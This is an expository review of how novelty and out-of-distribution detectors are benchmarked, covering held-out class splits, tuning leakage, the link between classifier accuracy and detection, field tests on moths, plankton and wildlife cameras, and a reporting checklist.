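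The size of an improvement also varies with the held-out class. The extra task adds 15 points when cats are held out but only one when ships are, so a researcher who tested only on ships would probably have dropped the idea.

This is another reason to rotate the held-out class, as Ahmed and Courville recommend. *Hi-OSCAR* reports similar variation with human activities, where each of the three held-out activities was the hardest for at least one method.

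Ahmed and Courville give their first average as 34.9% ± 0.4, where 0.4 is how much the average varied over three training runs. The standard deviation between held-out classes is about 11 points, which is the better guide to how the method might do on another class. A paper should report both, as well as the lowest result.

A detector's result in its worst domain can be far below its average. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested CLIP-based detectors in 17 domains, and every detector did very badly in at least one. Even the detector with the best worst-domain result accepted 89% of the novel images in that domain at the 95% threshold.

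Researchers can compare two methods fairly despite a large spread between classes by comparing them class by class. The extra task improved results on all ten classes, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if each difference were equally likely to go either way. The true chance is higher because the ten classifiers share most of their training images. ODIN beat the softmax score on eight classes and lost on two, so its lead is less certain.

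### Tuning without the held-out classes

ODIN has two settings, a temperature that divides the logits and the size of a small change it makes to each image. Its inventors tuned them separately for each novel dataset. Ahmed and Courville object that someone deploying a detector won't have examples of the anomalies, so they kept both settings fixed in every test. They chose the weight of the extra task by classification accuracy on known validation images.

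Tuning on novel images remains common. *One Model, Many Behaviors* uses a validation set with both known and novel images for detectors that need tuning. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* lists tuning on held-out novel data among the usual ways to set up a detector. A benchmark builder who allows this can reserve some novel classes for tuning and exclude them from the test, as ICONIC-444 does. The scores then apply only to users who have some novel images.

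Choosing a detector by its test results is also a form of tuning. In one comparison, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each combination of network, test set and measure. This is a reasonable way to show how hard the test sets are, but nobody could have made those choices before seeing the test results.

The builder can set the threshold using only known images, by setting aside some that the classifier didn't train on and finding the score below which 95% of them fall. *SmoothOperator* leaves out a measure called open-set accuracy because setting that measure's threshold requires a stand-in set of novel images, often from a different dataset.

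### Whether a better classifier is a better detector

Researchers often compare a new method with a plain classifier that scores inputs by their maximum softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues suspected these classifiers were undertrained. They trained three methods on the standard class splits and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC.

That figure pools several datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and novel digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, so some of the correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between the datasets. The ImageNet comparison avoids this problem by using the same data for every network. Its correlation was 0.88 for the hard held-out classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

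Vaze and colleagues then retrained the plain classifier and two specialised methods, OSRCI and ARPL+CS, with longer schedules and more varied image distortions. OSRCI generates images that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them, and trains on these as unknowns. ARPL+CS learns points in feature space that represent what each class is not. The table shows AUROC averaged over six standard tests.

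| Method | Earlier published results | Improved training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.0% | 92.8% |
| Maximum logit | – | 94.6% |
| OSRCI | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| ARPL+CS | 93.0% | 94.5% |

The baseline gained 15.6 points, about 13.9 from improved training and 1.7 from switching to the maximum logit. This brought it within 0.03 points of ARPL+CS before rounding. OSRCI had been almost two points ahead of the baseline but fell six points behind once both had the improved training. Its published advantage was therefore little evidence that generating images helps.

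Higher classifier accuracy might improve detection, because classifiers tend to be unsure about the images they misclassify, which makes those images look novel. *One Model, Many Behaviors* separates known images that a classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong. With the maximum softmax probability, the average AUROC is 90.7% for the first group and 67.7% for the second. If these two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy by ten points would raise overall AUROC by 2.3 points by moving images from the second group to the first.

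This is too small to explain the 22 points that training added on CIFAR-10, so the training must also have made novel images easier to separate. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. But calibration concerns images of known classes, so a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs can still be very confident about a truck.

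Ahmed and Courville found a case where higher accuracy didn't help. They covered a random 16 × 16 patch near the centre of each 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image to prevent overfitting.

| Training | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 34.9% ± 0.4 |
| With masking | 96.3% | 34.4% ± 0.7 |
| With the extra task | 96.8% | 40.2% ± 0.2 |

The half-point drop in detection under masking is within the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish the claim that masking hurts detection. The experiment does show that accuracy can rise without detection improving, but it can't show much about large gains in accuracy because the ordinary classifier was already at 96%.

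Larger studies also find that the relationship between accuracy and detection weakens among accurate networks. Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet networks and found a rank correlation of 0.65 overall, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the correlation was 0.38 among ResNet-50 networks with accuracy up to 76.2% (the standard version's accuracy) and slightly negative among those above it.

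Vaze and colleagues' results are good evidence that a comparison with an undertrained baseline is worthless, and that improving a weak classifier usually improves detection. They don't justify using accuracy to choose between two strong classifiers, so the builder has to measure each one's detection performance.

### Methods from both traditions on the same tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on each field's usual benchmarks. They compared ordinary training, ARPL+CS and outlier exposure, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a collection of outlier images.

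The table gives the average AUROC with the maximum logit as the score. The first two columns are for small images, and the last is for the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For that benchmark, Wang and colleagues tried two outlier collections, scene photographs from Places and web photographs from YFCC15M.

| Training | Six cross-dataset tests | Four open-set tests | Semantic Shift Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
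| Ordinary | 94.4% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| ARPL+CS | 95.1% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.6% | 93.6% | 81.0% (Places), 74.2% (YFCC15M) |

(The paper prints 80.8% and 71.1% for the last two averages, but the eight results behind each one give the figures above.)

Outlier exposure came first on the small images and last on the large benchmark. Wang and colleagues attributed its success to the 300,000 outlier images used in the small tests, which closely resemble the novel test images. The outlier collections used on the large benchmark were less similar to its novel classes. Even among the four open-set tests, outlier exposure led only on the three based on CIFAR. On the fourth, TinyImageNet, it scored 80.2%, behind ordinary training (81.3%) and ARPL+CS (84.8%).

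So the small tests partly measured how well the outlier collection matched the test data. Outlier exposure also uses information that the other two methods lack, and a results table should include a note about this.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and detection performance are positively correlated on small datasets and negatively correlated on large ones. The evidence is limited, since each trend is based on only four training methods, two of which are outlier exposure. Their results with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, are more informative because the two kinds of test would lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about it. Mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%. With the maximum logit, AUROC fell from 94.4% to 86.6% on the cross-dataset tests but rose slightly on the open-set tests, from 90.3% to 90.7%.

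Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy scores as the most consistent. But most of the 525 networks that Galil and colleagues tested did worse with the maximum logit than with the maximum softmax probability, although switching to the maximum logit improved their best vision transformer's performance by 10.6%.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* helps explain such disagreements. It attributes 21% of the variation in AUROC to the particular pairing of network and detector, far more than to either alone. Several detectors worked best or nearly best with the standard ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop them. A comparison on one network may therefore favour detectors that suit that network.

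**Recent detectors.** *TriScore* compares detectors on four class splits drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and MNIST. The average AUROCs are:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 84.9% |
| GEN | 84.7% |
| Maximum logit | 84.6% |
| TriScore | 83.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.4% |

All five detectors score within 1.5 points of each other. The new one does about the same as the oldest, and the paper acknowledges that results on these splits are not the best reason to adopt it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* takes a sensible approach to such cases: it groups statistically indistinguishable detectors and doesn't name a winner.

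Differences between papers can be much larger. With six CIFAR-10 classes known, the maximum logit has an AUROC of 84.7% in *TriScore*, 92.5% in Wang and colleagues' work and 93.6% in Vaze and colleagues'. Anyone who took the baseline from the first paper and a new method from the third could report a nine-point gain unrelated to the method. Researchers should rerun the baseline on their own network and splits.

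### Reporting checklist

- **Detection:** AUROC for every held-out class, and average precision with the chance level beside it.
- **Threshold:** recall and the false alarm rate at a threshold set on known validation images, with the resulting precision at one or two plausible base rates.
- **Classification:** accuracy on the known classes and, if the system also has to label images, the open-set classification rate.
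- **Spread:** the variation between held-out classes and between training runs, reported separately, plus the worst class.
- **Tuning:** every setting, how the researcher chose it, and whether any novel images played a part.
- **Extra data:** any outlier images or pretraining that one method had and another lacked.
- **Baselines:** the maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and nearest-neighbour scores, run on the same splits with equally careful training.
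- **Networks:** results from at least two networks with different designs or training recipes.
- **Comparisons:** the difference between methods on each held-out class, with ties reported as ties.

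## Do class splits predict detection of novelty in deployment?

No published study seems to have scored a set of detectors on a class split and then checked whether the same ones did best in deployment. The evidence is less direct: some researchers have built splits that look more like deployment and compared the scores, and one team tested detectors on a split and then tried them on moths from a Panamanian island, some of which probably belong to species with no scientific name yet.

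### The case for splits

A class split suits a task where the novel inputs are new classes, and identifying species is the clearest example. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) note in *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* that a standard checklist has about 2.1 million known species, of which only 1.4 million have any record in GBIF, a public database of wildlife observations. Most species on land have no scientific description. A moth classifier's inputs will therefore keep including species that nobody could have put in its training set, and holding out some documented moth species imitates this fairly well.

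A class split also separates the effect of new classes from the effect of a change of camera. Researchers can repeat the test with other classes held out, whereas they can't find new undiscovered species on demand to repeat a field trial.

### Changes in appearance

In deployment, new classes tend to appear together with new places, seasons and cameras. To measure how this kind of combined change affects scores, Noda and colleagues extended ImageNet-X, their split between sibling classes, to create ImageNet-FS-X. It keeps the same division of classes, but about half of its test images come from three variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, artificially corrupted ones, and renditions such as paintings and toys. Both known and held-out classes appear in these forms, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything that looks unusual.

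Noda and colleagues also built two splits, together called Wilds-FS-X, from image collections in which appearance changes naturally. The first uses wildlife camera photographs, with 91 animal classes drawn at random as known and the other 90 held out, along with the label "empty" for pictures without an animal. Some test images come from camera sites missing from the training data. The second uses satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, split at random into 31 known and 31 held-out types. Some of its test images come from different years than the training data.

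All nine detectors in the table use CLIP. The last four also learn from a few labelled images of each known class.

| Detector | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| GL-MCM | 75.4% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
| NegLabel | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| EOE | 77.1% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| CLIPN | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
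| CoOp | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| LoCoOp | 73.7% | 68.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| NegPrompt | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| IDPrompt | 67.4% | 62.3% | 60.2% | 51.4% |

Adding the altered images lowered every detector's AUROC by between 3.7 and 7.3 points but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.90, and the same detectors come first and last. Someone who used ImageNet-X to choose a detector for ImageNet-FS-X would have chosen the best one but overestimated its score by about six points.

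Noda and colleagues also report that the detectors trained on a few images lost more than the others, perhaps because they had adapted to the look of those images. The evidence for this is thin. The detectors with this training lost 5.9 points on average and the others lost 5.3, and CLIPN, which had no such training, had the largest single loss.

NegPrompt ranks first on both ImageNet tests but last on the wildlife camera images, where NegLabel, second to last on ImageNet-X, ranks first. The rank correlation with ImageNet-X is −0.43 for the wildlife camera images and 0.62 for the satellite images, but with only nine detectors, neither is clearly different from zero. So the ranking held when the style of the images changed, but not when their subject did. A benchmark builder who can't do everything should probably get images from the right domain before dealing with blur and lighting.

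*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* provides similar evidence. The best zero-shot detector changed in 7 of the paper's 13 deployment settings, and NegLabel did well only where its list of extra names covered the kind of novelty in the test.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the wildlife results. First, the detectors rely on a classifier that is usually wrong. Without extra training, CLIP correctly named only 8% of the known animals at familiar camera sites and 15% at new ones. Second, better classification didn't reliably improve detection. CoOp, which uses the same score as MCM but learns its text prompts from example images, raised accuracy at the familiar sites to 41%, but its AUROC was five points lower than MCM's. On the satellite images, CoOp improved both accuracy and AUROC.

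The other reason is that this test gives a detector credit for flagging empty pictures as novel. Wind and moving grass set off wildlife cameras all the time, so an empty picture is about the least novel thing such a camera produces. Some of the extra names in NegLabel's list may describe scenery, which could be part of why it leads.

### Novelty that is not in the dataset

People have already found, named and photographed every held-out class in a split. A class that first appears in deployment may be rarer and harder to tell from the known classes than any class in the dataset.

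Chen and colleagues tried to choose better substitutes for their benchmark, Open-Insects. For each of three regions, they trained classifiers on the region's moths and tested them on three kinds of novel image:

- **Nearby species:** moths recorded in the region or just beyond its borders but missing from the training set. These stand in for undiscovered species.
- **Australian species:** 4,662 kinds of moth, standing in for invasive species from far away.
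- **Other animals:** mostly other insects, with some spiders and their relatives.

The training and test images all came from GBIF, which limits differences in how people took them. The table gives AUROC for northeastern North America, with 2,497 known species, and Central America, with 636.

| Score | N. America: nearby | N. America: Australian | N. America: not moths | C. America: nearby | C. America: Australian | C. America: not moths |
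|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 86.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| Maximum logit | 75.0% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.0% | 79.9% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 83.0% | 91.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.6% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 88.1% |

Nearby species were the hardest for all four scores in both regions. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because moths from the same area also tend to be more closely related.

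Which detector looks best also depends on the held-out group. In North America, the four scores are within about two points of each other on animals that aren't moths, such as beetles and spiders, with nearest neighbour highest. On nearby moths, nearest neighbour is ten points below the softmax score. The results for western Europe are similar. In Central America, where the training set is less than a tenth as large, the maximum logit is about as good as the softmax score on nearby species.

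As a field test, Chen and colleagues then photographed moths of 160 species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The Central American classifier had been trained on 27 of them. DNA sequencing suggested that 59 of the other 133 were new to science. The substitutes were reasonably well chosen. Of the documented island species outside the training list, 25 were in the team's worldwide list of moths, and 76% of those were also in the nearby group.

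They set the threshold of each of the best detectors from the benchmark so that it flagged 95% of the images of nearby species. The last three columns of the table show the detectors' results on the island.

| Detector | AUROC, nearby species | Recall on the island | Novel images missed | Known images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP-MSP | 86.5% | 97.5% | 5 | 37 |
| LogitNorm | 87.6% | 95.4% | 9 | 36 |
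| Energy, trained on other moths | 90.1% | 90.4% | 19 | 36 |
| RMDS, pretrained | 89.0% | 92.9% | 14 | 26 |
| LogitNorm, pretrained | 88.4% | 95.9% | 8 | 36 |
| NovelBranch, pretrained, trained on other moths | 92.1% | 95.4% | 9 | 35 |

The last two columns follow from the paper's reported precision and recall if there were 197 novel images. All six pairs of percentages fit that number exactly, but the paper gives the total as 191, so one of the counts must be wrong.

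Recall stayed close to the intended 95%, and every detector flagged more than 94% of the 59 likely new species. This is the best evidence so far that held-out classes can stand in for undiscovered species.

This result is weaker than it sounds because of the false alarms. If the known species had about as many images each as the novel ones, there were only about 40 known images in the test, and five of the six detectors flagged nearly all of them. A detector that flags almost every moth will also flag the new ones. The island photographs came from the team's own survey and the training images from a public database, so perhaps all the island photographs, including those of known species, differed somewhat from the training images.

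The scores from the split also didn't predict which detector would do best. Since each threshold was meant to catch 95% of the novel images, a higher AUROC should have led to fewer false alarms. Only RMDS had clearly fewer false alarms, and it ranked third of six by AUROC. Six detectors and a few hundred images are too few to be conclusive, but nobody seems to have published a closer comparison.

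**Plankton.** Underwater monitoring cameras record many things that would not appear on a list of species. Han, He and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* when they divided the 92 classes of a collection from Daya Bay, China. The 54 known classes are those that monitoring staff most want to find, such as jellyfish, which can clog a power station's cooling system. They held out 26 rarer or less important kinds of plankton as near classes, and 12 classes of clutter, such as bubbles, particles and body fragments, as far classes. They also tested on seven unrelated datasets, including house numbers and CIFAR-10.

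| Score | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| Maximum logit | 94.7% | 87.7% | 94.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.97% |

ViM, which combines the logits with information from the features, was the best of 22 detectors on both new plankton and clutter (bubbles and particles). The other four scores in the table differ by at most 1.5 points on new plankton but by up to 9 on clutter, so a split by species alone would have made them look interchangeable. The unrelated datasets exaggerate the differences and make the softmax score look worst on what should be its easiest task.

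These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. For each detector, Han and colleagues report the best result from up to nine kinds of network, and they chose the network separately for the plankton column. The images also all come from one bay, so the test doesn't show how a detector would perform in another bay. Even ViM accepts 23% of the other plankton at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known plankton, and 64% at a threshold that accepts 99%.

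**Apple leaves.** Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network on 8,527 orchard photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four diseased and one healthy. The novel images were cars, textures and flowers from three existing datasets, so this was a cross-dataset test rather than a field test.

The results are still a useful warning that an accurate classifier can fail to detect novel images. The network classified the leaves with an average accuracy of 93% per class, but its maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers, both worse than guessing. (Shah's text also gives the flower result as 58%, roughly the AUROC with the ranking reversed.) Replacing the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs raised the scores to 75.1% and 79.4% without any novel images. Training the network to tell leaves from 1,600 pictures of unrelated objects raised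 them to 93.8% and 95.2%.

But a grower is more likely to photograph a disease missing from the list than a sports car. A class split would have tested whether the model detects such a disease, for example by holding out rust and training on the other four classes. Here, that split would have been closer to deployment than the test with field photographs and outside datasets.

### Defects, faults and fraud

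Many anomalies that people want to catch, such as a worn bearing or a fraudulent payment, are changes within a class. A detector that is good at finding new classes can be poor at finding these changes, as results for PatchCore and Transformaly on product defects and CIFAR-10 show.

Benchmark builders can turn some defects into classes. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues drilled holes in pasta, broke it and marked it with coloured dots, and they burned or painted other items, which produced 53 classes of damaged goods. This method covers only damage that the builder can think of and reproduce, so it leaves out faults that nobody expected.

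The alternative is to collect anomalies that people recorded in the course of their work. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, did this for tables of numbers. They started from TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from the web and the code-sharing site GitHub, and proceeded as follows:

1. Discard small or badly incomplete tables, which left about 11 million, and set half of these aside for another benchmark.
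2. Keep tables where exactly one value in a column of categories contains a word such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect". Rows with that value are the anomalies.
3. Remove duplicates, and remove tables where a supervised classifier can't separate the anomalies from the other rows with an AUROC of at least 60%.
4. Inspect the remaining 2,907 tables by hand. About 1,300 really concerned anomalies, and 790 were left after removing more duplicates.

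The resulting benchmark is called OddBench. The third step removes anomalies that the recorded columns don't reveal. This makes OddBench easier than deployment, where such anomalies remain, for example among a bank's payments.

Ding and colleagues used the other half of the tables, plus some standard classification datasets, to build 856 class splits. In each, the largest class is normal, and rows from the other classes make up 5% to 20% of the data. The researchers call such splits a "vital proxy" for detecting new concepts. The two collections went through similar filters, and the same 14 detectors ran on both, so they are well suited to checking whether class splits predict the detection of fraud and faults. The main results pool them with a third, synthetic collection, so they don't show whether this is true. However, the researchers publish every detector's result on every dataset, so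 someone could calculate the rank correlation between the two collections in an afternoon. This would be new evidence, although it would compare two benchmarks rather than a benchmark with deployment.

In both collections, a supervised classifier trained on labelled anomalies consistently beat the best detector trained only on normal rows. An organisation with good records of past faults should probably train a classifier on them, and keep a novelty detector for faults that aren't in the records.

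### Which changes matter

Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argue that no general collection of datasets can tell users which detector to choose. They demonstrate the problem with a deliberately crude detector that counts how many values in a table row fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training values for their column. On ADBench, a popular collection of 57 datasets, this detector ranked second of five, ahead of Deep SVDD, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

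The crude detector fails, for example, when the normal points form a ring around the origin. A point in the middle of the ring is far from all of them, but its horizontal and vertical positions are both ordinary, so its score is zero. A user whose anomalies lie inside the ring could not tell from the ADBench ranking that the detector would miss them.

Röchner and colleagues propose replacing the overall ranking with rankings by scenario. A scenario is a group of applications with the same technical requirements, whatever their field. The requirements include the type and frequency of anomalies, the kind of data, the time available and whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. Autonomous driving and power grids might share a scenario, because both need immediate answers from a stream of measurements. Fraud and network attacks might share another, because in both, someone tries to make the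 anomaly look normal, which doesn't happen in a CIFAR-10 class split.

One objection is that this would leave the field with dozens of small benchmarks, and that researchers could pick the one where their method wins. Röchner and colleagues reply that comparisons across unlike datasets are "broad but shallow", and that the scenario, not the researcher, should determine the measure. They would create a scenario only if it covered enough applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike. They concede that a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good result on another in the same scenario. How far rankings carry over within a scenario has to be tested, and Noda and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Wildlife and satellite images both involve new classes and new conditions, but different detectors do best on each.

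Datasets also need better descriptions for this to work. Röchner and colleagues criticize OddBench's labels for recording only simple statistics, such as whether a dataset has more than 20 columns, or a language model's guess at the field the data came from. (Klüttermann is an author of both papers.) *ReTabAD* is an attempt to fill this gap. It provides 20 tables with written descriptions of their columns and domain, on the grounds that the definition of an anomaly depends on this context.

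### Choosing a split for a wildlife camera

Different wildlife cameras can need quite different splits. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) had in mind devices that recognise dangerous animals near farms and scare them off. Their known classes are buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino. The held-out classes are six other African species, such as the cheetah and the hippo, most of them chosen because they can resemble the known ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 82.4%, and maximum softmax probability reached 74.4% with the same network.

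Both came from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Networks pretrained on wildlife did worse, but this may be weak evidence about wildlife pretraining. One of them, trained on millions of animal pictures, was only 8% accurate on lions when Muthivhi and colleagues reused its features, which suggests that the features didn't suit their setup.

This split is sensible for a device that has to ignore everything except five species, since zebras are among the other animals it will encounter. It would be wrong for a survey camera in the same reserve, which should recognize zebras reliably and flag animals that have never been recorded there.

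Suppose the reserve has 60 survey cameras and a list of 30 species. The staff should first write down what they want to happen in each situation:

| What the camera sees | Wanted response | Images for the test |
|---|---|---|
| A listed species at a new site or in bad light | Accept | Listed species from cameras left out of training |
| An unlisted wild species | Flag | Species from neighbouring areas |
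| Cattle or dogs | Flag | Domestic animals, scored separately |
| No animal | Discard | Empty pictures, scored separately |
| A listed animal with a snare wound | Flag for the vet | Photographs of injured animals |

Only the second and third rows are class splits. The last needs its own collection of photographs, and probably its own detector.

The staff could follow Chen and colleagues and hold out a dozen species that live in neighbouring areas, since those are the most likely to turn up. A random draw from a worldwide dataset would include species that live far away, such as kangaroos. To see how much the result depends on the choice of species, the staff could also hold out the listed species five at a time, which takes six more classifiers. Each classifier should be trained on species labels, because one trained on a single "antelope" label is unlikely to flag a new antelope species.

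**Cameras.** They should leave out some cameras as well, say 15 of the 60, and keep each burst of pictures together. Muthivhi and colleagues grouped similar images before dividing them, so that near-copies wouldn't end up in both training and test. Three comparisons are then possible:

- Held-out against listed species, all at familiar cameras. This is the ordinary class split.
- Held-out against listed species, all at new cameras.
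- Listed species at new cameras against listed species at familiar ones. Here the AUROC should be near 50%.

If the third figure is 75%, the detector is reacting to places. Held-out species from a single waterhole would then look novel because of the waterhole rather than the species, so the staff should compare them with listed species from the same waterhole.

Any species used to tune the detector should be left out of the test, because a detector tuned on cattle, for example, may have learned about cattle and not much about new species in general. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that detectors fitted with examples from the novel dataset in the test had inflated AUROCs compared with detectors fitted with examples from other novel datasets. The inflation shrank as the comparison detectors learned from more datasets, but it was still shrinking at the largest number available.

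**Workload.** Suppose the cameras take 20,000 pictures of animals a month, of which 20 show an unlisted species, and the detector catches 16 of these. If it also flags 5% of the listed animals, someone has to look through about 1,015 pictures to find the 16. If all the cameras are at new sites and the rate there is 15%, the number is about 3,000. The staff may accept the first workload but not the second, and they couldn't have worked out which to expect from a single AUROC.

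The staff can run a trial by holding out a species that already lives in the reserve, since a real newcomer may appear only twice a year, too rarely for a test. They train a second classifier without warthogs and run it alongside the ordinary one on live pictures for a few months. People check the pictures that the ordinary classifier labels as warthogs, plus a sample of the rest, and count how many warthogs the second system flagged as new. This gives hundreds of test cases with the reserve's real light, mud and camera angles, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle an animal that is harder to recognise than a warthog. Repeating the trial with ten species and several detectors would show whether the class-split scores had predicted the results in the field.
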